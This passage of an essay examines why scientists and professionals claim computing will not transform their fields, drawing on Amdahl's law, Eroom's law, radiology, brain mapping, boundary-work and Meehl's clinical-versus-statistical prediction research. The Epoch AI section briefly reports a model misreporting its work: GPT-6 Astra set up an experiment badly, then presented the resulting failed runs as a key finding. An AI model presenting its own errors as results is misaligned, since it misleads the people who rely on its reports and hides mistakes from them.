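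The writer and technologist Ramez Naam used this reasoning against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. He pointed to computational chemistry, where a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s and the calculations are still hard. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supposes that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking until intelligence levelled off at twice that of the first AI. The sum converges for the same reason as Lorenz's.

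Naam's premise is a guess, though, and he admitted that his calculations left out new hardware, which is a large omission in a claim about what growth in computing can achieve.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, gives a more general reply. Proofs that a problem is hard usually apply to finding exact answers in the worst case, meaning the hardest examples anyone could construct. In practice, people seldom face the worst case and can often accept an approximate answer. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, although the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

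The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, notes that a limit on all digital computation might plausibly apply to human brains as well. To outperform people, machines would then need only better rules of thumb. Specialists who argue that a problem is too hard for computers therefore have to explain how they solve it themselves. If they approximate, a computer may be able to do so too.

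The argument that complexity is a real obstacle is sound when approximate answers are useless and typical cases are as hard as the worst ones. Cryptographers choose problems with these properties. Biologists and linguists would have to show that their problems have them too, not just that their subjects are complicated.

### The brain in 2026

The sceptics have so far been right about the brain itself. Myers's readers soon told him about Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who was then saying that a computer could simulate an entire human brain within ten years. Markram knew how intricate neurons are, so expertise does not always make people cautious. No such simulation appeared in those ten years, or in the six years since.

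Wiring maps have come further. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* that Google, the HHMI Janelia research campus and their partners had mapped the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The mapped system has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The first complete map of an animal's nervous system, published in 1986, was of a worm with 302 neurons, so the number mapped has doubled about nine times in forty years. Reaching the human brain's 86 billion or so neurons would take another nineteen doublings, or until about 2110 at the same pace. Two points are too few to establish a trend, and the cost of sequencing shows how suddenly such a pace can change, but this estimate is about 80 years later than Kurzweil's date of 2030 for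 reverse-engineering the brain.

Within days of the fly map's release, people posted videos of virtual flies playing Doom and Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose source code Mineault could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw.

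Allen and Greaves's bird example applies here too. The map gives the connections between neurons, but building a working copy also requires knowing how each neuron responds to its inputs and how the connections change. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats recording neurons' activity and simulating neurons as separate subjects from mapping. The Spanish science agency SINC came close to restating the complexity brake when it wrote in *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* that as the map grows, so does the evidence that understanding the brain takes much more than mapping it.

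Lincoln Cannon objected to this argument almost at once. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) argues that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon had brain scanning in mind, which has not yet produced a thinking machine, but the principle was right. Developers built the language models that now write software and prove theorems by training large networks on text, without a scientific theory of cognition, and they still cannot explain much of what those networks do.

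Allen and Greaves allowed for building intelligence from scratch, but they wrongly assumed that somebody would have to understand intelligence to write the program. They therefore expected the complexity that slows neuroscience to slow AI as well. Kurzweil's best reply was that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. But he also expected studies of the brain to supply methods that would speed AI up, and they have supplied rather little beyond the loose idea of a network of simple units.

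A neuroscientist who says that computing will not soon explain the brain can therefore still be right however capable AI becomes, because the goal of neuroscience is to produce an explanation. By contrast, the reason Allen and Greaves gave for their forecast about machines has already failed, although the forecast itself runs until 2045 and could still prove correct.

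## The view that computing speeds only part of a field's work

A field can change slowly even when computers solve some of its problems well, if most of its time goes to things that happen away from the computer. A drug company, for example, has to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse. Specialists who make this argument can accept the computing trend. They claim only that their field has a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become, and that faster computers do not speed up that step.

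### Amdahl's law

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the underlying argument in 1967, when he was considering how much a computer would gain from extra processors. Suppose a fraction *p* of the total time goes on work that can speed up, and this work becomes *s* times faster. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows, *p/s* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *p*). Imagine a drug that takes twelve and a half years to get from idea to approval, with computation taking 20% of that time. If the computation became instant, the drug would still take ten years, so the whole process would go only 1.25 times faster. The ceiling rises steeply once most of the work can speed up:

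| Share of the time that becomes instant | Greatest possible speed-up | What remains of 12.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 10 years |
| 50% | 2 | 6.25 years |
| 75% | 4 | about 3 years |
| 90% | 10 | 15 months |
| 99% | 100 | 6 or 7 weeks |

The same formula applies to smaller gains. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI evaluation group randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If such work filled half of a research project and nothing else changed, the whole project would go 1.29 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, which suits AI well because anyone can time the program to see whether it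 has improved.

Amdahl's law also implies that repeated improvements to the same step save less and less time. If computation in the drug example became ten times faster, it would take three months out of a total of ten and a quarter years. Any further speedup could then save at most those three months. A field that has used computers for decades may therefore have little more to gain from faster ones unless it uses them for different work.

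### Fewer drugs per dollar

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called the pattern Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelt backwards. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of new laboratory methods, puts the total decline at about 80-fold.

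The drug industry had plenty of computing power and data. *Managing risks in drug discovery* points out that an ordinary smartphone has more than ten times the power of Deep Blue, and that the data held by one large European biology institute doubled about every year. Yet *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that a new drug still takes ten to fifteen years to reach the market, and that only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved.

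Amdahl's law cannot explain the whole decline, though. A bottleneck limits how much a process can improve, but it doesn't make the process 80 times less productive. According to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, the number of new drugs a year stayed roughly flat from the 1950s to the 2010s while spending kept rising, so something else must have made each drug more expensive.

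Scannell and colleagues offered several explanations. Old drugs that work stay on the market, so new ones have to improve on them. Regulators have become less willing to accept risk, and companies tend to add people and complexity to their research. The industry also moved from slow work with animals to high-throughput screening, in which machines test huge numbers of molecules against a chosen target.

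The move to screening matters most for the argument about computing. *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a follow-up that Scannell co-wrote in 2016, argues that the industry used up or abandoned the laboratory models that best predicted how patients would respond. By its analysis, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a model's results and clinical outcomes can outweigh a tenfold gain in screening speed. On this account, drug companies made screening much faster but were held back by how well their models predicted patients' responses, which they partly neglected.

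The follow-up also criticises the popular idea that earlier researchers had already picked the "low hanging fruit". People who say this often have no measure of how hard the remaining drugs are to find, except that research has become less productive. Their argument is circular because they then use that difficulty to explain the lower productivity. The same objection applies to Allen and Greaves's complexity brake if the only evidence for it is that progress has been slow.

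Computing could still help a lot by predicting which drugs will fail. Failures account for about 75% of the cost of developing a drug, according to the review of laboratory methods. If a computer could identify every failure in advance, the cost per approved drug would fall by three quarters, even if each trial took as long as before. That would reverse about eighteen years of Eroom's law, or two halvings.

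Rentosertib, a treatment for a scarring lung disease, is one example of an AI-designed drug. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule, and had a candidate in about eighteen months. People first received it in November 2021. More than three and a half years later, in June 2025, Nature Medicine published encouraging results from a twelve-week trial with 71 patients, but a trial that small cannot settle whether a drug works. Scannell's figures end in 2010, before this work began, so they cannot show whether AI will change the trend.

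### Radiology after Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks from outside radiology, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on a paper written with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan pairs this remark with a projection that the profession will grow for decades.

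The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than when Hinton made his forecast, according to The New York Times. Mayo is only one employer, but that growth does not fit Hinton's description of a profession on the edge of a cliff. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

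The evidence on images partly supports him. In January 2026 The Lancet published a randomised trial by Gommers and colleagues of breast screening among about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI reduced reading work by 44%. AI improved the screening, but the trial did not test AI working alone.

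If reading scans took half of a radiologist's week, cutting that time by 44% would free 22% of the week. The hospital could then employ fewer radiologists or do more scans. A better image reader does not speed up radiologists' other work, which includes talking to patients and other doctors and carrying out procedures.

Even this may not fully explain why the profession keeps growing. Narayanan says the projected growth doesn't seem to come from anything radiologists are known to do better than AI, and suspects that a job is more than a bundle of tasks. Legal responsibility for a diagnosis may be part of what a list of tasks leaves out, and a more accurate program would not remove it.

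Researchers in the Swedish trial also had to wait until the next screening was due, because they wanted to know how many cancers doctors would find between screenings. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with faster chips, the researchers would need to study more women or follow them for longer to be surer of the result.

### AI as a normal technology

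Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, extend the bottleneck argument to AI in general. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because it brings benefits only when people use it. They therefore don't think a disappointing new model or a breakthrough should change whether people agree with them.

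Their best argument is their repeated finding that AI takes on parts of a job that are unlikely to be the bottleneck, because earlier technologies have already brought most of the available gains there. In the drug example, this is true once computation has shrunk to three months. Regulation or other outside constraints tend to cause the remaining delays. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although failing to modernise has obvious disadvantages.

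Narayanan argues that every stage between an invention and its effects has a speed limit. Developers have to turn a new method into a reliable product, and a high test score does not show that they have done so. Passing the bar exam, for example, does not show that an AI system can do a lawyer's daily work. People then have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt, as factories did when they switched to electricity. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because they had to learn on real roads, where safety limited the pace.

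Some of the gains may also cancel out. Narayanan and Kapoor name legal services and scientific research as fields where competition turns higher productivity into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, for example, each side has twice as many to answer, and the case may not end any sooner.

Narayanan adds that specialists know far more than AI experts about what AI can and cannot do in their own work. This is a better defence of exceptionalism claims than an appeal to complexity. Applying Amdahl's law to a field requires knowing how much time each task takes, and radiologists knew that better than Hinton did. But it also requires knowing which tasks AI will be able to do in ten years, which radiologists don't learn from working in a hospital.

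The thesis is hard to test. Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades, but he and Kapoor decline to say what 2035 or 2045 will look like, and they admit that many readers find their framework almost tautological. One of their examples suggests that a barrier to adoption can fall quickly. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released its slower but more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose a model automatically, so the low use was partly due to a badly designed menu and not only to slow-changing habits.

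### Ways round a bottleneck

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, accepts that bottlenecks exist. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are of little use without enough planes. A field with plenty of intelligence may still be short of other things, such as data, time for experiments or permission from regulators. He also accepts that some systems are too chaotic for any intelligence to predict much further ahead.

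He nevertheless guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and able to work alone for weeks. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if at least 90% of the present time can be shortened. In the drug example, the share that computation alone could shorten was 20%.

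Amodei says many biologists have long believed that AI can analyse their data better but cannot produce more data or improve its quality. He replies that they are thinking of AI as a tool for analysis, while he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods. Neither the 20% nor the remaining 80% would then be fixed. For instance, an AI system might develop a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on live animals.

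Amodei thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are ways of measuring or altering living things, and he believes more talent could increase the rate of these discoveries tenfold. His main example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from the immune system of bacteria. He says scientists had known of this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could repurpose it. The example is weaker than it looks, because scientists had seen the DNA sequences in the 1980s, but experiments didn't show that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. Some of the delay was therefore laboratory work, which is the kind of bottleneck he needs AI to get round.

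His claim that many projects can run at once is stronger, because Amdahl's law limits how soon each project can finish but not how many can run. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson similarly pointed out that people with more processors can take on larger problems instead of just solving the old ones sooner. If AI produced a hundred good drugs instead of one, and each took ten years to test, medicine would have a hundred new drugs after ten years, provided there were enough patients and clinics for all the trials.

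Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Covid vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. They also had advantages that most drugs lack. Governments paid for factories in advance, and the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers soon caught it. Amodei acknowledges that drugs against ageing would be much harder to test, because ageing takes decades.

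His argument is strongest where a step is slow because people lack knowledge, as when a poor animal model sends a useless drug into trials. Better science can shorten that step. His argument is weaker where the delay comes from law or from people's unwillingness to change. He hopes AI could also help improve the trial system. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI are external to it, and should be, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

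Nobody can check the forecast yet, because it covers the years after powerful AI arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. He calls it a guess, and his company sells the technology. Biologists report using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They use language models widely for reviewing literature, writing and coding, and doing these tasks faster does not shorten experiments.

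### Epoch AI's test on its own work

When Epoch AI tried to automate its own desk work, it found bottlenecks there too. In an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe how Epoch gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

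Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because a person still has to find and fix each mistake, so the figure does not mean a 65% saving in time. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A researcher would have to understand the whole experiment to catch that, which could take almost as long as setting it up properly.

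The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. When Epoch asked for a graphic in its own style and supplied many examples, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one, while Epoch's designer made a clear one. Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

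Once a model can do a task reliably, people can stop checking its work closely and save much more time. This has already happened with simple charts, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates making them.

Bottlenecks can therefore make progress look slow until shortly before a job changes completely. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks. When AI can do six of them instantly, the job goes two and a half times faster, and when it can do nine, the job goes ten times faster. A specialist who judged by the first six tasks would badly underestimate the effect of the next three. But if the tenth task is a two-year clinical trial, the whole job will still take two years.

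## The view that the claims reflect professional interests and habits of judgement

A fourth explanation of exceptionalism claims looks at the people who make them. Specialists who say that computers will not transform their field are also saying that it will go on needing specialists. Their interests, such as income, authority and research money, may therefore influence what they say. When Hinton made his forecast, for example, radiologists had jobs at stake and he did not. The explanation also includes habits of judgement, which could mislead even somebody with nothing to lose.

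### Boundary-work

Philosophers have long tried, with little success, to find a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Scientists still have to draw the line whenever they decide what to teach or publish. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn uses the term boundary-work for the ways scientists mark off their field and defend its authority. He found that they draw the line in different places for different opponents.

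His main example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, when British scientists had few jobs and little money. Tyndall's rivals were the clergy and engineers. He stressed that science was useful and rested on observed facts when he argued against the clergy, who still had great authority over questions about nature. He also backed a proposal, never carried out, to have the nation pray for the patients of one hospital and compare death rates before and after. He stressed abstract theory when he argued against engineers, who had built the steam engines and telegraphs and who many people thought had managed without science. Both descriptions of science were true, and he used whichever one suited the argument.

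In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences did much the same within a single report. The government wanted to stop the Soviet military from using American research, and the Defense Department had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optics conference. The panel replied that university research was basic science, of little direct use for building weapons, and should stay free of controls. But when it argued for better funding, the panel told legislators that America's technological lead depended on scientific research.

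Gieryn did not study claims about computers, but his account predicts that if exceptionalism claims are boundary-work, specialists will change their reasons to suit the audience. A biologist might tell a software company that cells are too intricate to compute, then write in a grant application that biology has become a computational science. Comparing what the same people tell different audiences would test this. The account does not easily explain specialists who give everyone the same reason, especially when doing so costs them money.

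Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall or the panel of bad faith. He thinks it is too cynical to treat scientists' descriptions of their work as illusions invented to serve their interests, but naive to forget that scientists compete for money and power like everyone else.

### Competition for tasks

Andrew Abbott, also a sociologist, argued in *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, a 1986 paper on English and American lawyers, that scholars had studied how professions organise themselves but neglected who controls the work. Two years later, he extended this into a general theory in *The System of Professions*. A review written for librarians, also called *The system of professions*, describes his professions as competing for jurisdiction, the accepted right to deal with a particular kind of problem.

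Abbott thought a profession's strength in this competition came from its abstract knowledge. Occupations without such knowledge can still obtain licences, as beauticians do, or write a code of ethics, as estate agents do. But *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes his argument that "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks". Abstract knowledge also lets a profession take over new problems, as medicine did with alcoholism.

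Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Inference is the reasoning that connects a diagnosis to a treatment when the right treatment is not obvious. Outsiders can easily take over work that needs hardly any inference. His theory therefore suggests that a profession facing a capable machine will give up the routine part of its work and redefine the job around the rest. This can look like cheating to an outsider, because the skill the profession calls essential is always one that machines still lack.

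A claim that serves a profession's interests need not be dishonest. If radiologists say that their job is more than reading scans, and the rest of the job does take half their week, they are describing it accurately. A fair test is whether they called the other work essential before a machine could read scans. If the theory is right, professionals should also be far less sceptical about machines that take over somebody else's work.

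### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie studied the people who designed and relied on the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he asks whether people who know a technology intimately trust it more. He found that the people who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy doubted them more than the people who only used them. The greatest doubts came from people who opposed the missiles, such as Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate in 1964 who wanted the money spent on bombers. The trough in the title is the users' low point on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

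A university reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), makes the fair criticism that the graph's horizontal axis mixes how much people know with whose side they are on. Goldwater's doubts, for example, had at least as much to do with his support for bombers as with his distance from the laboratory.

Evidence from climate science on MacKenzie's view is mixed. "The more you know about models, the less you trust them," the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, although she still relies on them because scientists keep checking them against observations. But Myanna Lahsen, who interviewed climate modellers and watched them work, found that they were sometimes worse at spotting their own models' faults than the people who used the models. She also found it hard to separate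 makers from users, because people at several sites contribute to the same model.

Exceptionalism claims involve knowledge of both a scientific field and AI, but a biologist is usually close only to biology and an AI researcher only to AI. MacKenzie's pattern suggests that each will see the problems in their own subject and underestimate those in the other. Hinton fits this quite well, since he knew neural networks intimately but was much too sure about radiology. Markram, a neuroscientist, does not fit, because he was far too optimistic about simulating the brain.

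The pattern also cannot show whose confidence is justified, because an expert who knows the technology's weak points may say the same thing as an opponent who wants it to fail.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists have measured one part of this explanation unusually well. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. In clinical prediction, a professional judges the case from its facts. In statistical prediction, somebody applies a fixed formula to recorded data. The two methods differ in how they combine the facts, so a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient as an input.

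Meehl was a psychotherapist as well as a researcher. In his presidential address to the Midwestern Psychological Association, he said that clinicians had "practically unduplicable powers" because they are organisms like their clients. But he did not expect those powers to show up in plain prediction.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison of the two methods to 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted which of 3,000 Illinois prisoners would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 facts about each one, such as age and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases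 undecided.

In a 1943 study, college counsellors and an equation each predicted new students' grades. The equation used only an aptitude test and the student's school record. The counsellors had both, plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men. The gap was larger in a 1941 study, in which psychiatric staff tried to predict how 343 people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The staff classified about 45% of the patients correctly, compared with about 81% for a 30-item scale. The staff had an advantage too, since they also judged the outcomes and may have remembered their forecasts.

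Meehl found about 20 such studies by 1954. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in all of them, once later work had corrected a statistical error in one study. William Grove and his colleagues later collected 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnoses to business failures. They counted a difference as decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct.

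| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula decisively better | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Professionals decisively better | 8 | 6% |

Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. Grove and Lloyd later wrote in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction* that Meehl's conclusion had held up extremely well for half a century.

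Nearly half of the studies were ties, so the common summary that formulas beat experts is too strong. But in most of the studies the professionals had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. The eight studies in which professionals did better had nothing obvious in common, so they do not point to a type of case that is best left to professionals. The professionals' experience and training made little difference to the results.

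A tie also favours the cheaper method. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. Mechanical methods are not always cheaper, however. Grove and Meehl note that in 1996 a computerised report on a common personality test cost about $30, while a clinician earning $30 an hour could interpret the test in 10 to 40 minutes, which would cost $5 to $20.

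Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. Each formula diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated. It used the clinician's own weighting of the test results, but applied it the same way every time. The improvement was small, but 15 studies have found the same thing.

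This research shows that professionals can go on preferring their own judgement for decades when a simpler method is at least as good. It does not show that more computing would help a field, because a clerk could have done Burgess's sums by hand. It also concerns predictions about health and human behaviour, which are only a small part of what biologists or linguists do.

### Three objections

Grove and Meehl answer 17 common objections to statistical prediction, including the objection that statistics about other people are irrelevant because every patient is unique. They imagine a patient who asks a doctor how often an operation works. If the doctor answered that the patient was unique and should not want to be a mere statistic, they argue, the patient would be right to feel cheated. They add that someone forced to play Russian roulette only once would still care whether the revolver held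 one bullet or five.

They do accept that uniqueness makes it hard to choose which group to compare someone with. Meehl used himself as an example. An insurer could start with the death rate for 75-year-old white men, raise it for his damaged heart valve, then lower it because he walked five miles a day and had given up smoking. Each figure is correct for its group. But ten yes-or-no facts already produce 1,024 groups, and most of them will soon contain too few people for a reliable figure.

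Another objection is that the important evidence, such as nurses' notes and family histories, is in words and cannot go into a formula. Grove and Meehl reply that people can code anything they can write down, for example by counting how often reports on a young offender use words like "aggressive". They concede that this loses some of the flavour of a good case history, but there is no sign in the studies that the flavour improves predictions. The objection is even weaker now that language models can process the notes directly.

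Some clinicians accept the research but claim to be exceptions to it. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies that each test five clinicians, with only one or two of the hundred beating the formula. A clinician who claims to be as good as those one or two should have a record of successful predictions to prove it.

### The broken leg

Sometimes a person should overrule a formula. Meehl imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor has broken a thigh bone and is in a hip cast. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but the sociologist should clearly abandon the 84% estimate.

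Clinicians often say that they depart from a formula for reasons of this kind. The claim is doubtful, because a clinician whose departures were right more often than wrong would do better than the formula overall, and clinicians seldom do. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make yes-or-no predictions about 100 patients and disagree about 20. They score the same on the other 80, so the clinician does better overall if he or she is right about more than half of the 20.

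Grove and Meehl point out that many disagreements between clinicians and formulas are not deliberate and happen only because people weigh evidence inconsistently. Suppose a clinician and a formula disagree in 20 cases. Five are genuine special cases, or "broken legs", and the clinician is right about 4 of them. The other 15 are slips, and the clinician is right about only 4 of those. The formula is therefore right in 12 cases and the clinician in 8, but someone who followed the formula except in the 5 special cases would be right in 15. Grove and Meehl therefore want clinicians to overrule a formula only when the evidence is very clear. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this advice.

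The cast justifies overruling the equation because nobody doubts that the leg is broken or that a person in a hip cast will stay at home. An exceptionalism claim needs the same agreement about both the fact and its effect. Almost everyone agrees that cells are intricate, but people disagree about how much that limits what computers can do. A law that requires a two-year trial comes much closer to meeting both conditions, as long as it stays in force.

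### Distrust without a job to protect

Fear of unemployment does not fully explain the distrust of formulas, because people with no job at stake share it. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Their habits of judgement outweighed their financial interest in choosing the model.

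Patients behave similarly. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge reported in 2019 that about 40% of students offered a stress assessment signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, but only about 26% did when a computer would. People worried that a machine would overlook what was unique about them, an objection Grove and Meehl had also heard from clinicians. Those who saw themselves as especially different from others were the most reluctant, and the reluctance faded when the researchers described the machine's care as tailored to the individual.

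Surveys about work show a similar gap between what people expect for others and for themselves. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2016, about two thirds of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work then done by humans within 50 years, but 80% of workers expected their own job to survive in its current form. In 2023, Pew found that 62% expected AI to have a major effect on workers in general over the next 20 years, while 28% expected a major effect on themselves. Two Pew reports from 2025 suggest that the gap remains. In one, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and in the other, 32% of workers expected it to reduce their own opportunities.

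These answers do not prove that people are fooling themselves. If AI transformed the jobs of 28% of workers, most people would call that a major effect on the workforce. The figures from 2016 are harder to reconcile, though a job can survive while a computer does much of the work in it. Workers also know their own jobs better than other people's, so they notice more of the difficult parts that a machine would have to handle. Vanity would produce the same gap between what people expect for their own jobs and for others', and the surveys provide no way to distinguish the two explanations.

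### Ledley's application

The history of computing in biology is a good test of whether specialists resist computers to protect their position. In November 1959 Robert Ledley asked the NIH for $426,304 to run a biomedical computing centre for a year, and for similar sums in later years. The budget did not include a computer, because the Air Force had promised him two old ones if he could find somewhere to house them. The NIH quickly turned him down.

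Ledley had given laboratory scientists some reason to feel threatened. He promised that computers would simplify work on proteins by shifting the burden from experiments to analysis. Abbott's theory suggests that people who made their living from experiments would resist this.

But November also describes an application that a disinterested reviewer might well have rejected. Ledley wrote that his team would extract rules from earlier research on proteins, but did not explain how. He also promised a program that would accept rules written in ordinary sentences. November noted in 2018 that computers could still generally follow only the simplest written commands. Language models now routinely follow more complex ones, but this is more than sixty years after Ledley's proposal.

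Scientists at the NIH had also heard too many exaggerated claims about computers. Two people sympathetic to computing joked in 1965 that they were surprised nobody had said computers could raise the dead. The agency normally required every project to have clear medical uses, whether or not it involved a computer. Its treatment of Ledley therefore looks more like a general dislike of speculation than a defence of biology against computers.

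That policy had mixed results. The NIH supported an atlas of protein sequences by Ledley's colleague Margaret Dayhoff, which helped lead to GenBank, the public database of genetic sequences. But in 1973 the NIH cut off nearly all support for Ledley's foundation. He needed a project that would pay his staff, and by 1974 he had developed the first whole-body CT scanner.

### Moore's law as a reason to wait

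Fifty years after Ledley's application, leading biologists often compared their field with computing. "We have put Moore's law to shame," Alan Guttmacher, a leader of the genome institute, told a meeting of health educators in 2009. Eric Lander, another prominent geneticist, said that sequencing "beats Moore's law hands down". The institute's website had a chart showing the cost of a genome falling below the line for Moore's law, with instructions for reusing the data.

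The chart was accurate about sequencing, but patients had seen little benefit. November argues that the comparison helped scientists persuade the American public to wait. People had watched computers improve within their own lifetimes, so they were willing to tolerate setbacks in a field that seemed to be moving even faster. The comparison also suited members of Congress, who seldom look beyond their current term, because the institute could report a lower sequencing price every year even though a cure might take decades.

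The promises continued even though the benefits had not arrived. In 2015 the NIH relaunched "personalised medicine" as "precision medicine", and its director predicted some notable successes in the near term. Two years later, another federal office announced that the era of precision medicine was dawning. A company that made genetic-testing equipment, and so had an interest in the findings, commissioned the consulting firm's report on the genome project's economic impact.

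Scientists who promised less could fail to win funding. In 1990 Helen Donis-Keller complained that an NIH panel had refused to fund her work on a genetic map because it was not innovative. "I never said it was innovative," she said. "But it is important and doable."

November thinks it would be unfair to call all this a con. The institute also did much dull and valuable work, such as setting standards and making laboratories share their data. The boasting helped it keep funding for a project that did need decades.

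Biologists' change of tone is roughly what Gieryn's account predicts. In 1956 the heads of the NIH institutes said they had no use for a computer, and half a century later their successors were telling the public that biology had outpaced computing. But computers had become far more powerful in the meantime and biologists had found uses for them, so people who simply followed the evidence would have changed their minds too.

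### Motives on both sides

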